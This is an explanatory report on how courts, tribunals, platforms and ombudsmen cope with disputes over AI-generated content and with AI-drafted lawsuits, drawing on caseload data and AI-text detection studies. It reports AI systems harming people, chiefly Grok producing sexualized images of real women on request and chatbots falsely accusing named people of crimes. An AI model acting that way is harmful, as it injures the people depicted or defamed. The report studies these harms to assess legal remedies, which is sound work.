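# Can courts and dispute-resolution bodies handle the volume of disputes generated by AI content?

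## The disputes, the institutions and three tests of scale

Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, has made it easier to create content that injures people, such as fake nude photographs, false accusations and copies of other people's work. It has also made it easier to write legal complaints, about that content or anything else. Both changes affect institutions that adjudicate, meaning they decide disputes by applying rules to facts. These include courts, tribunals, arbitrators, ombudsmen, insurers' claims departments and the teams that handle complaints at online platforms. Most of them developed when bringing a dispute took money or effort, which kept the numbers down. It is unclear how well they can decide disputes once bringing one becomes easier, partly because most of the evidence on overloaded institutions comes from surges that AI did not cause.

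Around January 2, 2026, Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, found sexualized images of herself under a photo she had posted on X. According to her federal complaint, which Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) describes, other users had asked Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, to make the images, and Grok had posted them. Some showed her without her hijab. She says she reported the images to X at once, but X hid them only from her. She went to the police the next day, and they later advised her to make her account private. On November 18 she sued xAI and X Corp. in California. No court has yet ruled on her allegations.

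Where else a person in her position can go depends largely on where she lives. Since May 2026, US platforms covered by the Take It Down Act have had to remove an intimate image and its copies within 48 hours of a request. This includes deepfakes, according to a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) notice reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). If the platform does nothing, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells victims to report it to the agency, which can pursue the platform but does not decide the individual's case or award her money. In the European Union, a user can take a platform's refusal to an out-of-court dispute settlement (ODS) body, a certified outside body that reviews moderation decisions under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act. Small claims courts hear modest claims for money under simplified rules, but in the US they generally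 cannot order anyone to delete anything. Al-Khatahtbeh needs a higher court because she wants up to $250,000 per violation and an order that would make xAI filter Grok's output.

The Canadian province of British Columbia has added its own route through the Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that also handles small claims. The tribunal can order platforms to take down an intimate image, real or AI-generated, and can award damages. It can award up to C$75,000, compared with C$35,000 in the provincial court and no limit in the province's Supreme Court (B.C. government, 2026).

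None of these routes excludes all the others, so one image can lead to a platform report, a police file, a complaint to a regulator and a lawsuit. Anyone counting disputes has to decide whether to count these as one dispute or four.

### Two kinds of dispute

Al-Khatahtbeh's suit is a *dispute about AI content*, meaning a dispute over something that an AI system made or allegedly made. Disputes over a chatbot's false statement about a real person or a model's copy of a protected work also belong in this category. An *AI-written claim* is a claim on any subject, drafted wholly or partly with generative AI.

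Many AI-written claims have nothing to do with AI content. In *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, the trade reporter Spencer Lee (2026) described a wave of suits against mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments, by self-represented litigants, people without a lawyer. Attorneys told him that invented citations and long-discredited arguments appeared throughout the filings. *LA Film School Whistleblower Lawsuit Thrown Out After Plaintiffs' ChatGPT Use* (Fuster, 2026) reports that a whistleblower suit accusing the Los Angeles Film School of student loan fraud was dismissed with prejudice in October 2026, after the plaintiffs had used ChatGPT on a filing. They cannot bring the suit again. Lawyers at the firm Stradley Ronon, writing in Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*, say the volume of such filings keeps rising.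 They advise the companies being sued, as does much of the bar that comments on the subject, which is a reason to wait for the court data before accepting their account.

The two kinds of dispute grow for different reasons. Disputes about AI content should rise with the amount of harmful material and the number of victims who learn that they have a remedy. AI-written claims rise in every field of law as drafting gets easier, so a court that has never heard a deepfake case can still be overwhelmed.

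A dispute in British Columbia comes very close to being both. CP24's *Elon Musk's X platform handed $100K penalty* (2025) reported that the applicant, whom the Civil Resolution Tribunal calls TR, wanted X to delete an image altered to show her head on a masculine body. It is not public whether AI was used to alter the image, and the tribunal did not need to decide, because the provincial law covers altered images either way. But TR, who represented herself, disclosed that she had used AI to help write her side of the case. The tribunal's vice-chair, Eric Regehr, reviewed the result in *Re X Corp* (2025). Her reply attributed a quotation to paragraph 150 of a real case that has only 124 paragraphs.

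Regehr had warned her about this in an earlier ruling, and he refused to compensate her for her time because of it. But he found for her on the main issue and ordered X to pay the maximum penalty, C$100,000, even though her argument contained fiction. Screening out claims that show signs of AI drafting could also reject valid complaints like hers.

### How a claim moves

In an ordinary court, a civil claim, which seeks a remedy rather than a criminal conviction, starts when the claimant files a document saying who did what and what the claimant wants. The claimant usually pays a fee and must formally deliver the papers to the defendant, which lawyers call service. The defendant then has a fixed time to respond, normally 21 days in US federal court. A defendant who ignores the claim risks a *default decision*, a ruling against a party that did not pay, answer or supply required material. A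 defendant who responds can argue that the law offers no remedy even if every allegation is true, and the judge decides that question first.

Claims that survive move on to evidence. The two sides exchange documents, question witnesses and sometimes hire experts, and this stage accounts for most of the cost. If no important fact remains in dispute, the judge can decide the case from the written submissions. Otherwise it goes to trial, though most cases settle before then. The loser can appeal, typically by arguing that the judge got the law wrong rather than by asking for a fresh look at the facts.

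Each of these steps protects somebody but takes up the time of a judge, a clerk or an opponent. The other institutions save time by dropping some steps. Lawyers group many of these institutions under *alternative dispute resolution* (ADR), which means settling disputes outside court.

In arbitration the parties agree by contract to let a private decision-maker rule, often through terms of service that a user accepted without reading. In her complaint, Al-Khatahtbeh states that she never accepted xAI's terms, and a detail like that can decide whether a case stays in court. The arbitrator usually allows less exchange of evidence than a court would, and there is almost no appeal. An ombudsman takes complaints that a company has already had a chance to fix and investigates them itself, so the customer does not have to build a case. A platform complaint is shorter still: the user fills in a form,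 and a moderator or software compares the post with the rules, frequently without asking the person who posted it. An ODS body then reviews that decision, mostly on the written file.

A claims office, such as a benefits agency, an insurer or the administrator of a settlement fund, works differently because a claim has no opponent at the start. Staff or software check the claim against fixed criteria and pay or refuse it. The claim becomes a dispute only when the claimant contests a refusal, first inside the office and then, if the rules permit, before a tribunal or a court.

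British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal falls somewhere between a court and a complaints form. According to its *Intimate Images* guide, a free questionnaire directs the applicant to the right form, a case manager gathers the evidence, and an independent legal expert decides the case, all online or by phone. The tribunal can accept evidence that a court would refuse. It can also issue a takedown order when the applicant doesn't know who posted the image, so it may hear from only one side. The applicant then has to send the order to the platform herself.

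| Route | Who bears the cost of deciding | Does the decision bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Platform complaint | The platform | The platform applies it; the user can go elsewhere |
| ODS body (EU) | Mostly the platform; the user pays nothing or a nominal fee | No |
| Regulator | Taxpayers | Makes no ruling on the individual complaint; can act against the company |
| Ombudsman (for example the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service) | The firms it covers, through levies and case fees | Binds the firm if the customer accepts it |
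| Arbitration | The parties; in US consumer cases mostly the company | Yes, and courts overturn it only on narrow grounds |
| Claims office | The agency, insurer or fund | Stands unless the claimant contests it |
| Civil Resolution Tribunal (British Columbia) | The province; no fee for takedown or penalty claims, fees for damages claims | Yes; courts can enforce it and review it |
| Small claims court | Taxpayers and a filing fee | Yes, often with limited appeal |
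| Higher court | Taxpayers and filing fees, with each side's lawyers on top | Yes, subject to appeal |

The table leaves out respondents' costs. TR later applied for a second penalty against X and paid no fee. X spent about US$119,000 on lawyers (Steacy, 2026, *X can’t be ordered to delete intimate image from platform*) and asked the tribunal to make TR pay. Regehr refused, partly because such an order could have a "chilling effect" on people with claims against very large companies. That seems right for someone in TR's position. But it also means that respondents can face large legal bills from claims that are free to bring, and cheap drafting makes that gap easier to exploit.

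The tribunal also differs from the courts on privacy. It must ban publication of the applicant's name when it decides a takedown or damages claim. Courts are public by default, and a group of women suing xAI over Grok deepfakes had to fight to stay anonymous. A federal judge in California ruled that they could, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*.

### Three tests

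*Throughput* is the number of disputes an institution closes in a given period, and the test is whether it closes them as fast as they arrive. An office that receives 100 claims a month and closes 95 will have 60 people waiting after a year and 300 after five. The backlog will keep growing unless the office adds staff or simplifies its procedure, or claimants give up. British Columbia's tribunal seems to do well on this test. The provincial government says it had resolved 389 of the 486 intimate-image submissions it received between January 2024 and the spring of 2026. It received about nineteen a month and had roughly five months' worth still open. However, "resolved" may include claims that people dropped, and nineteen a month is a low volume.

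*Accuracy* requires an institution both to treat similar cases alike and to decide them correctly, since it can be consistently wrong. Accuracy is much harder to measure than throughput because there is no independent record of the right results. Researchers use indirect signs, such as how often an appeal changes the outcome or how often two people deciding the same file agree. Default decisions escape most of these checks. In a 2024 case summarized in Harper Grey's *Damages Awarded Under Intimate Images Act* (2024), the respondent never took part, so no one argued the other side. The tribunal reused its findings from the earlier takedown order and gave the applicant C$5,000, then the most it could award. The result may well have been correct.

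*Legitimacy* can mean that an institution has the right to decide (normative legitimacy) or that the people affected accept that it does (perceived legitimacy). An institution can have a great deal of local support but a weak claim to authority over people elsewhere. When X went to court to challenge the order to delete TR's image, the province's attorney general said in a statement from the B.C. government (2025) that she was "deeply disturbed". Techdirt's *X And Canada Fight Over Takedowns And They’re Both Wrong* asked whether a provincial tribunal should be able to order a worldwide takedown.

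TR's case also shows how an institution can pass one test and do badly on another. She got a quick ruling on the first penalty, on September 4, 2025, just under five months after she applied on April 8, even though she had trouble serving X. But the record was thin. Tribunal staff had sent X the wrong form, and X put a few lines in a box for additional comments, then ignored several invitations to say more. Regehr read its objection as an attack on the constitutionality of the provincial law, which the tribunal has no power to consider. He also rejected the idea that X had made "every reasonable effort" to comply by geoblocking the image so that it couldn't be viewed in Canada.

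Fourteen months later the same decision-maker, considering the same image and the same geoblocking, found that X *had* made every reasonable effort. The main difference was in X's submissions, which now included an expert's affidavit that the image would be legal in the United States and an argument from comity, the principle that a law should not be read so as to intrude on other countries' sovereignty. Regehr called it "unfortunate" that X had not made its full case the first time. The Canadian Press' *B.C. tribunal rules X can’t be fined* (2026) described the new ruling as reversing the original fine, but according to Steacy's fuller account, Regehr refused a second penalty while the first was still under challenge in court. Unless X's conduct had improved in some way that neither report mentions, the two rulings cannot both be right. The tribunal took five months to make the first ruling,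 and fourteen months later the court reviewing it had still not published a decision.

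## How much AI content turns into disputes

British Columbia's tribunal can count the intimate-image submissions it receives, but nobody knows how many such images of the province's residents go online. Most harmful content never leads to a complaint. The workload AI content creates for courts, tribunals and complaint desks depends on the share that does, and that share can change a lot even if the amount of content doesn't.

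### From injury to dispute

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) gives the standard account of how injuries become disputes. People must first recognize that an experience has injured them ("naming"), then hold someone else responsible ("blaming"), and then ask that person or company for a remedy ("claiming"). A claim becomes a dispute only if the other side rejects it, wholly or partly. Delay counts as rejection if the claimant takes it for one.

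Their example is a shipyard worker who, after ten years of installing insulation, takes trouble breathing for granted. Until workers like him came to see asbestosis as a disease, no employer or court had a claim to decide. Only a small fraction of injuries become disputes, and most drop out early, at stages where no institution keeps records.

Someone with a grievance also has to know whom to pursue, and the claim has to be worth more than it costs to bring. AI affects all of these conditions, though not always in the same direction.

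Harmful content is harder to notice when it is a chatbot's answer, because usually only the person who asked sees it. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that Google's AI linked Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, to a state lawsuit over deceptive sales practices, though no government had ever sued the company. Wolf River found out only because customers cancelled contracts and explained why. A business whose customers leave without explaining may never find out.

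It is easier to find someone to blame when AI makes the content. Whoever posts a fake nude is often anonymous and may have no money, but the company whose model made the picture has a registered address and a legal department. People can also sue the company alongside others. *Defamation in the AI Age*, from the law firm Haynes Boone, describes a scenario in which a journalist repeats a chatbot's false accusations about a college football player, who sues the journalist, the newspaper and the AI platform.

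AI makes claiming easier by drafting the complaint. Felstiner and his co-authors suspected that help late in the disputing process, such as waiving court fees, mostly benefits people who have already named an injury and blamed someone for it. AI drafting looks like that sort of help. But people also ask chatbots whether something that happened to them is legal, and that could bring in claimants who would otherwise have dropped out. This second effect is plausibly the bigger one, but nobody seems to have measured it.

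### Sexual deepfakes

Most claims over sexual deepfakes go to platforms. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish such images without consent, and it gave platforms a year to set up a process for removing them within 48 hours of a valid request. Submitting a request takes a few minutes. Playboy's form, for example, *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, requires a signature, enough detail to find the image, a short good-faith statement that the person did not consent, and contact information. On May 20, 2026, just after the deadline, Newsroom America reported that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. A platform that ignores valid requests risks civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

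If the platform removes the image in time, there is no dispute in Felstiner's sense, because nobody has rejected the claim. If the platform refuses, the Act does not let the victim sue it, so any lawsuit would have to rest on another law.

Removals can also cause disputes. The Act shields a platform that removes lawful material in good faith and gives the person who posted it no procedure for objecting. Platforms have two days to check, so deleting is the safe choice. An American whose lawful picture is removed has little recourse, while a user in the EU could go to an ODS body.

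Victims who want money need a defendant who can pay. The sums range from the C$5,000 that British Columbia's tribunal awarded in 2024 to the $250,000 per violation that Al-Khatahtbeh wants from xAI and X. Some legislators are also targeting the companies that make the tools. Minnesota has banned "nudification" software, which removes the clothes from people in photographs, and xAI has sued to block the ban. Mike Masnick, writing on Techdirt, has no sympathy for xAI but thinks the law is "ridiculously overbroad" and will probably lose in court.

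There are estimates of how many sexualized AI images are made, but hardly any counts of the claims that result. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample in January 2026 that Grok had made about three million sexualized images in eleven days. In a 2025 survey by Thorn, a US child-protection nonprofit, about one in 17 people aged 13 to 20 said they had been the target of deepfake nudes. Removal requests to platforms are probably the most common type of claim, but they are also the hardest to count because the Take It Down Act does not require platforms to publish how many they receive.

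### False statements by chatbots

Defamation claims over AI output go to court, where the defendant is usually the company that runs the model. There are very few such claims. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, put the US total at nine in June 2026.

In the first major case, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to an embezzlement suit by a gun-rights foundation and described him as the foundation's treasurer (The Daily Record, 2025). A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist who received the answer had not believed or published it, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters could show no financial loss.

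The weight the judge gave to OpenAI's warnings is contested. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) argues that US law does not let a company escape liability with a disclaimer. It quotes the law professor Eugene Volokh, who says OpenAI can't advertise how well its model does on difficult exams and then tell a court that the output is "all just Jabberwocky". A Munich court took a similar view under German law in 2026. Google had argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to Richard Connor of Deutsche Welle, the judges held that an AI Overview, the AI-written summary at the top of Google's search results, was a statement in its own right. They ordered Google to stop spreading the false claims and pay 80% of the legal costs. Google said it would appeal.

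American plaintiffs have also been getting further since Walters lost. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who says Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left AI-specific questions for later. In September a federal judge in Illinois let part of a suit by James Keene, a former FBI operative, go ahead. Neither ruling decides who is right, and other cases have left court. A Maryland man whom Microsoft's Bing confused with a convicted terrorist had to take his claim to arbitration, and Starbuck settled an earlier suit against Meta.

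A claim's value depends mostly on whether the plaintiff can prove a loss. Wolf River can point to cancelled contracts and is asking for at least $110 million. Someone whom a chatbot falsely called a criminal to three strangers may have been wronged, but the claim would rarely cover a lawyer's first invoice. That probably explains the low number of suits better than any shortage of false statements.

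Court records can also miss new suits. In Minnesota, a plaintiff can start a suit by delivering the papers to the defendant, and Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) notified Google that the case might not yet have a court file. Reason later noted that a federal court had sent a Minnesota AI-libel case, probably this one, back to state court.

Two things could push the number up. The first is that false answers can return after someone complains. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes Keene's allegation that AI Overviews were still producing false claims about him in September 2026, long after he says he complained. In the Munich case, a search after the claimants' formal legal warning returned much the same accusations, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. Unlike a corrected newspaper article, an AI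 answer may repeat the same error for the next person who asks.

The other is the kind of error in the two suits that brought Volokh's count to nine. Sergii Grybniak, who ran a cryptocurrency offering, sued Google and X because their AI summaries said a federal court had held him responsible for fraud. The court had ruled against him only for failing to register the offering, and he settled the fraud allegations without admitting them. Invented crimes should become rarer as models improve, but slightly overstated summaries of real court records seem harder to eliminate, and many people appear in those records.

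### Copyright

Copyright owners bring far more suits than defamation plaintiffs do. ChatGPT Is Eating the World listed 85 US suits against AI companies on February 25, 2026 (*Map of AI Copyright Lawsuits*) and 139 on August 31 (*Copyright Suits v. AI Cos*, 2026), an increase of about nine a month. The pace seems to have held, since Harfield (2026) counted eight more in November (*Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*).

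Most of these suits are about the works companies used to train their models, not particular outputs. The list also overstates the number of separate disputes. Ted Entertainment alone accounts for seven entries, each against a different company, and some of the suits were brought by shareholders.

It also doesn't show how much one case can contain. In April 2025 the federal courts sent a dozen similar cases against OpenAI and Microsoft to a single judge in Manhattan, Sidney Stein. The parties have asked him to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, an exception to copyright, and on November 6, 2026 he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). US law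 allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work that the owner registered in time, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. If all 10.8 million works qualified, the minimum would be $8.1 billion. They won't all qualify, but figures like that make a copyright suit worth bringing when most libel suits are not. The authors who sued Anthropic in *Bartz* settled for about $3,000 a book.

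A photographer who finds an AI copy of one of their pictures on a website will usually send a takedown notice instead of suing. The site removes the picture, but if the person who posted it sends a counter-notice, the site puts it back within about two weeks unless the photographer sues. Few people sue over one picture, so the claim normally ends there. Copyright owners have sent Google such notices for more than ten billion web addresses in its search results, but that total does not show how many involved AI output.

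### Photos in refund and insurance claims

In refund and insurance claims, the claimant makes the AI content and submits it as evidence. For example, a customer uploads a generated photo of a broken lamp or a dented door. The shop or insurer then decides whether to pay, and becomes a defendant only if it refuses and the customer pursues the claim.

In December 2025 Wired described a Chinese crab seller whose customer sent AI-generated videos of dead crabs and asked for a refund. The seller noticed that the crabs' anatomy was wrong, and the police detained the buyer. Such effort is unusual for a small order. When examining a photo would cost more than the refund, a shop will often just pay, so the fraud never becomes a dispute.

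Better detection may therefore lead to more disputes. A shop that starts refusing suspicious photos will also turn away some honest customers. They can ask their card company to reverse the payment or go to small claims court, while a fraudster has good reason to give up. Insurance claims are worth more, often thousands of dollars, so insurers check them more carefully and claimants are more likely to complain to an ombudsman or sue.

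The available figures come from companies with an interest in the subject. Forter, which sells fraud-prevention software, told Wired that AI-doctored images in refund claims had risen by more than 15% during 2025. The insurer Allianz reported a 300% rise in manipulated images and documents in UK claims between 2021-22 and 2022-23, but ordinary editing apps accounted for much of the increase. Neither company said what share of all claims contained a fake.

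### Faked evidence in court

A faked exhibit usually adds work to an existing case instead of creating a new one. In September 2025 Judge Victoria Kolakowski in Alameda County, California, threw out a housing suit, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after concluding that the self-represented plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video of a witness. The possibility of fakes also lets people dispute real recordings. In a 2023 case over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers suggested that videos of Elon Musk talking about its driver-assistance software might be deepfakes, and the judge found the argument troubling. Both kinds of dispute take expert time and delay the case, which can cost more than a small case is worth.

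The federal courts have not settled on a rule for this. In August 2025 the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules published a proposed Rule 707, and the comment period closed in February 2026. The rule would admit machine-generated evidence offered without an expert only if it met the reliability standard for expert testimony. It could not take effect before December 2027. It also addresses a different problem, which is evidence that a party openly presents as the output of software, such as an accident reconstruction.

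When someone offers a fake video as real, the existing authentication rule requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. The committee drafted a tougher test for suspected deepfakes. If the opponent showed that a jury could reasonably find the exhibit fabricated, the party offering it would have to prove that it was more likely genuine than not. The committee kept the draft in reserve, partly because few such cases had reached the courts. Louisiana went further in 2025 with a law that requires lawyers to take reasonable care to verify their evidence.

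### One billion items a year

Suppose AI systems produce one billion items in a year. If one in 100,000 ends in a dispute, there are 10,000 disputes. If the share rises to one in 10,000, there are 100,000. The table uses invented rates to show how that could happen.

| Step | Lower case | Left | Higher case | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items made | | 1,000,000,000 | | 1,000,000,000 |
| Item injures someone | 1 in 100 | 10,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 10,000,000 |
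| The person notices | 1 in 10 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 5 | 2,000,000 |
| Blames someone they can identify | 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 1 in 5 | 400,000 |
| Makes a claim | 1 in 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 2 | 200,000 |
| The other side rejects it | 1 in 2 | 10,000 | 1 in 2 | 100,000 |

No step changes by more than two and a half times, but the changes multiply, so the number of disputes rises tenfold. If the other side in the higher case rejected one claim in ten instead of one in two, only 20,000 disputes would remain. A removal duty like the one in the Take It Down Act could therefore affect the total more than anything courts do.

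Richard Miller and Austin Sarat measured the later steps for ordinary grievances in *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (1980), using a survey of American households about problems worth $1,000 or more. Out of every 1,000 grievances, 718 led to a claim, 449 to a dispute and 50 to a court filing. If AI disputes went to court at the same rate, about one in nine, the two cases would produce roughly 1,100 and 11,000 lawsuits. The true share is probably lower, because many AI claims are about removing content and are worth little money.

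Nobody has measured what share of AI content ends in a dispute, and hardly anyone has measured the steps between publication and dispute. Thorn's survey gives some evidence on whether people notice fakes, since they can report only the ones they know about. The other available figures are estimates of output and counts of lawsuits. The rate probably also differs between kinds of content. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) says that language models generate billions of statements a day. Even at one billion a day and ten US libel suits a year, which is more than plaintiffs have been filing, about one statement in 36 billion would lead to a suit.

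The rate of disputes must be far higher for sexual images. If one in every 10,000 of the sexual images that Grok is thought to have made in those eleven days led to a dispute, there would be 300 disputes. British Columbia's tribunal, which serves more than five million people, took over two years to receive its 486 submissions about intimate images of every kind.

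## Measuring the load on courts and complaint bodies

The copyright and libel suits against AI companies make up very little of the US courts' work. In fiscal year 2025, the US federal courts received 41,490 civil cases involving self-represented litigants, about 18,000 more than in an average year before ChatGPT. If AI is adding much to the courts' work, it is through AI-written claims on old subjects such as debt, foreclosure and discrimination.

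### Federal cases without lawyers

To find out whether AI had changed who goes to court, Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, analyzed records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal 2005. They left out prisoners' suits and organized mass litigation. To measure the work within cases, they also analyzed 46 million docket entries from 54 of the 94 federal districts. Each entry records one event in a case, such as a motion, a response or an order.

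| | Before AI | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Self-represented cases a year | 23,210 | 41,490 (fiscal 2025) |
| Share of civil cases | about 11% | 16.8% (fiscal 2025) |
| Entries per self-represented case, first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 (spring 2025) |
| Entries per case with lawyers, first 180 days | 18.2 | 22.5 (spring 2025) |

The self-represented share of federal civil cases had stayed near 11% for almost two decades, through a financial crisis and a pandemic. The number of cases with lawyers hardly changed, so either people did not replace their lawyers with chatbots, or other represented plaintiffs took the place of those who did. Self-represented cases make up one in six federal civil cases but account for 59% of the growth.

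Nearly all of that growth comes from plaintiffs. Shah and Levy divided 86 categories of case by how often people had represented themselves before AI. The share of self-represented cases rose steeply in categories where it was already high, including civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, but barely moved in patent, product liability and insurance cases. This pattern makes sense if AI mostly helps with writing the complaint, because the complaint is a small part of the work in a patent case. The rise was also widespread. In all but six states, the 2025 count was higher than in any year before AI.

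Cases did not take longer. Among recently filed cases, only the quick ones have finished, so Shah and Levy looked only at cases that had had at least 180 days to end. About the same share ended within that time as in 2015–2019. Outcomes were also similar. Judges dismissed 63% of the self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, compared with 60% before AI. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, clear losses fell from 19% to 13%, and clear wins stayed below 1%.

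Shah and Levy claim that the figures are "difficult to rationalize without generative AI playing a role". They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the increase. Everybody got access to the same chatbots at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group of courts or litigants to compare with. Their claim is weaker than much of the commentary on the paper suggests, and I think it is about right.

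### Other explanations

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that the paper it answers attributes the rise in self-represented filings to AI and overlooks older causes. It says these filings began rising in 2021, two years before chatbots were widely used, as household debt grew and more borrowers, unable to afford lawyers, fell behind on payments. In 2025 the federal government also cut back enforcement, which left people to sue on their own. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had dropped or weakened 42 actions by October, and the Justice Department froze new civil rights litigation.

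The debt explanation fits poorly with Shah and Levy's counts. Falling behind on debts mostly turns people into defendants, but the number of cases with a self-represented defendant fell from about 4,650 a year to 3,896. The enforcement explanation does not fully fit the timing, because the self-represented share had already risen from 11.4% to 14.5% in fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024, before the change of administration. It could still explain part of the 2025 jump, which was the largest. It may also work together with AI, since someone who can no longer count on an agency may ask a chatbot how to sue.

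A second study, Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se*, offers evidence on when the rise began. It covers about 2.8 million federal filings and counts only self-represented plaintiffs. Their share averaged 11.33% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% afterwards, reaching 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. It was already 13.06% in the final year before the release, which gives Georgetown's objection some support. But the share grew by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year over the whole period before the release, and by about three points a year after it. The share didn't jump suddenly at the release date, which is consistent with people taking up the tools gradually.

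Cohen-Sasson also found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs who asked for a filing-fee waiver, which requires a sworn statement that they cannot pay, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. If poverty were driving the surge, that share should have risen, so the new plaintiffs don't seem to be mainly the poorest. Hardship could still be a factor, because many people who don't qualify for a waiver still can't afford a lawyer.

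Like Shah and Levy, Cohen-Sasson makes no causal claim. AI probably explains a good part of the increase. Neither study can say how much.

### Detecting AI in court papers

Shah and Levy looked for more direct evidence in the complaints themselves, running 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026 through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The last figure represents 36 complaints, so sampling error gives a range of about 13% to 24%. The sample includes lawyers' complaints, although Georgetown describes it as filings by self-represented people. Lawyers' complaints are overrepresented because the sample comes from an archive that depends on uploads by lawyers, journalists and researchers.

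Cohen-Sasson devised a measure of AI writing and applied it to 12,842 complaints filed by people representing themselves. The measure combines three signs of AI writing, which are even sentence length, varied vocabulary and words that chatbots overuse. Its threshold is based on complaints from before ChatGPT. Among complaints that did not use a court form, the share above the threshold rose by 13.9 percentage points.

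The two results are close, but they come from different groups and were measured with different tools. A third study suggests that any such estimate depends heavily on the researcher's choices. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, published in November 2026, describes a test in which one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings.

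AI detectors produce scores, and researchers have to decide which scores count as AI. *IdeaLens* (2026), a paper on detecting AI ideas in long texts, set its cutoffs so that 1% of human documents would be misclassified as AI. For the latest version of Pangram, it counted a text as AI when the AI-written share plus half the AI-assisted share was at least 50%. Shah and Levy flagged a complaint if Pangram gave any positive probability that it was AI-generated. These rules are all defensible, but they would give different totals of AI documents for the same set of filings.

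Legal writing makes the choice harder. Its narrow vocabulary and stock phrases give a detector less to go on, and the commercial tools may have been trained on little of it. *SnapJudge*, a 2026 paper on mathematical writing, reports that Pangram caught only about 32% of AI-written proofs when given text extracted from PDF files. Scanning can make detection worse by inserting symbols common in AI output into text that a person wrote. Court filings are also PDFs, though the results for proofs may not carry over to complaints.

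A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *s* be the share of AI-written complaints that a detector catches and *f* the share of human ones it flags by mistake. Then:

true share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In Shah and Levy's study, Pangram flagged 18% of complaints, and one error in 800 puts *f*, the false positive rate, at about 0.1%. The benchmark they rely on found that Pangram misses at most 3.8% of AI text, so *s*, the detection rate, is about 96% and the true share of AI complaints is about 19%. If Pangram did as badly on complaints as it did on the proofs, *s* would be 32% and the true share about 55%. The benchmark did not include legal text, as Georgetown points out, so there is no good way to choose between the two estimates.

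Georgetown also worries about false accusations, since detectors have a record of wrongly flagging people who write in a second language. The detector made one mistake in 800 old complaints, which is decent evidence that such errors did not inflate the overall figure. It is weaker evidence about people who began filing later, because their English may differ from that of earlier plaintiffs.

The Stanford researchers started with filings in which AI use was almost certain because a judge had caught the author citing invented cases. They compared new complaints with those filings and with complaints from before ChatGPT, and estimated what share looked more like the AI-assisted filings. In Santa Clara, that share rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a similar level in San Francisco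 and notes that the figure excludes debt collection cases. The method probably misses many people who edited their drafts, because the AI-assisted filings used for comparison came from people careless enough to cite fake cases. The estimate is cautious, and it is the best so far for state trial courts, which hear nearly all US cases.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show how many cases AI had added, because a plaintiff who used a chatbot to tidy up the grammar might have sued anyway. Filing counts are therefore better evidence of load than the text of the filings, which mainly makes it less plausible that AI had no effect on the counts.

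State filing counts also show little about AI's effect on caseloads. Civil cases in state courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. A researcher at the National Center for State Courts, which collects the data, said administrators did not know whether AI was the reason. It seems unlikely, because Pangram flagged AI text in only 1% of federal complaints from 2023, and the state increase came from contract disputes, a category that includes companies suing over unpaid debts.

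### How much more work

The number of self-represented cases grew by a factor of 41,490 / 23,210 = 1.79, and entries per case grew by a factor of 23.3 / 16.9 = 1.38. Multiplying these gives 1.79 × 1.38 = 2.47, or a 147% rise in the entries these cases generate. Shah and Levy report a 158% rise per court.

The difference comes from the number of cases. Dividing the reported factor of 2.58 by 1.38 gives 1.87, so cases per court must have grown by about 87% in the docket data, compared with 79% in the national count. The docket data cover 54 districts in a single quarter, spring 2025, while the national count covers all 94 districts over a full fiscal year. The two figures are reasonably close, and the docket figure is probably higher because filings that spring were above the annual average or were growing faster in those districts.

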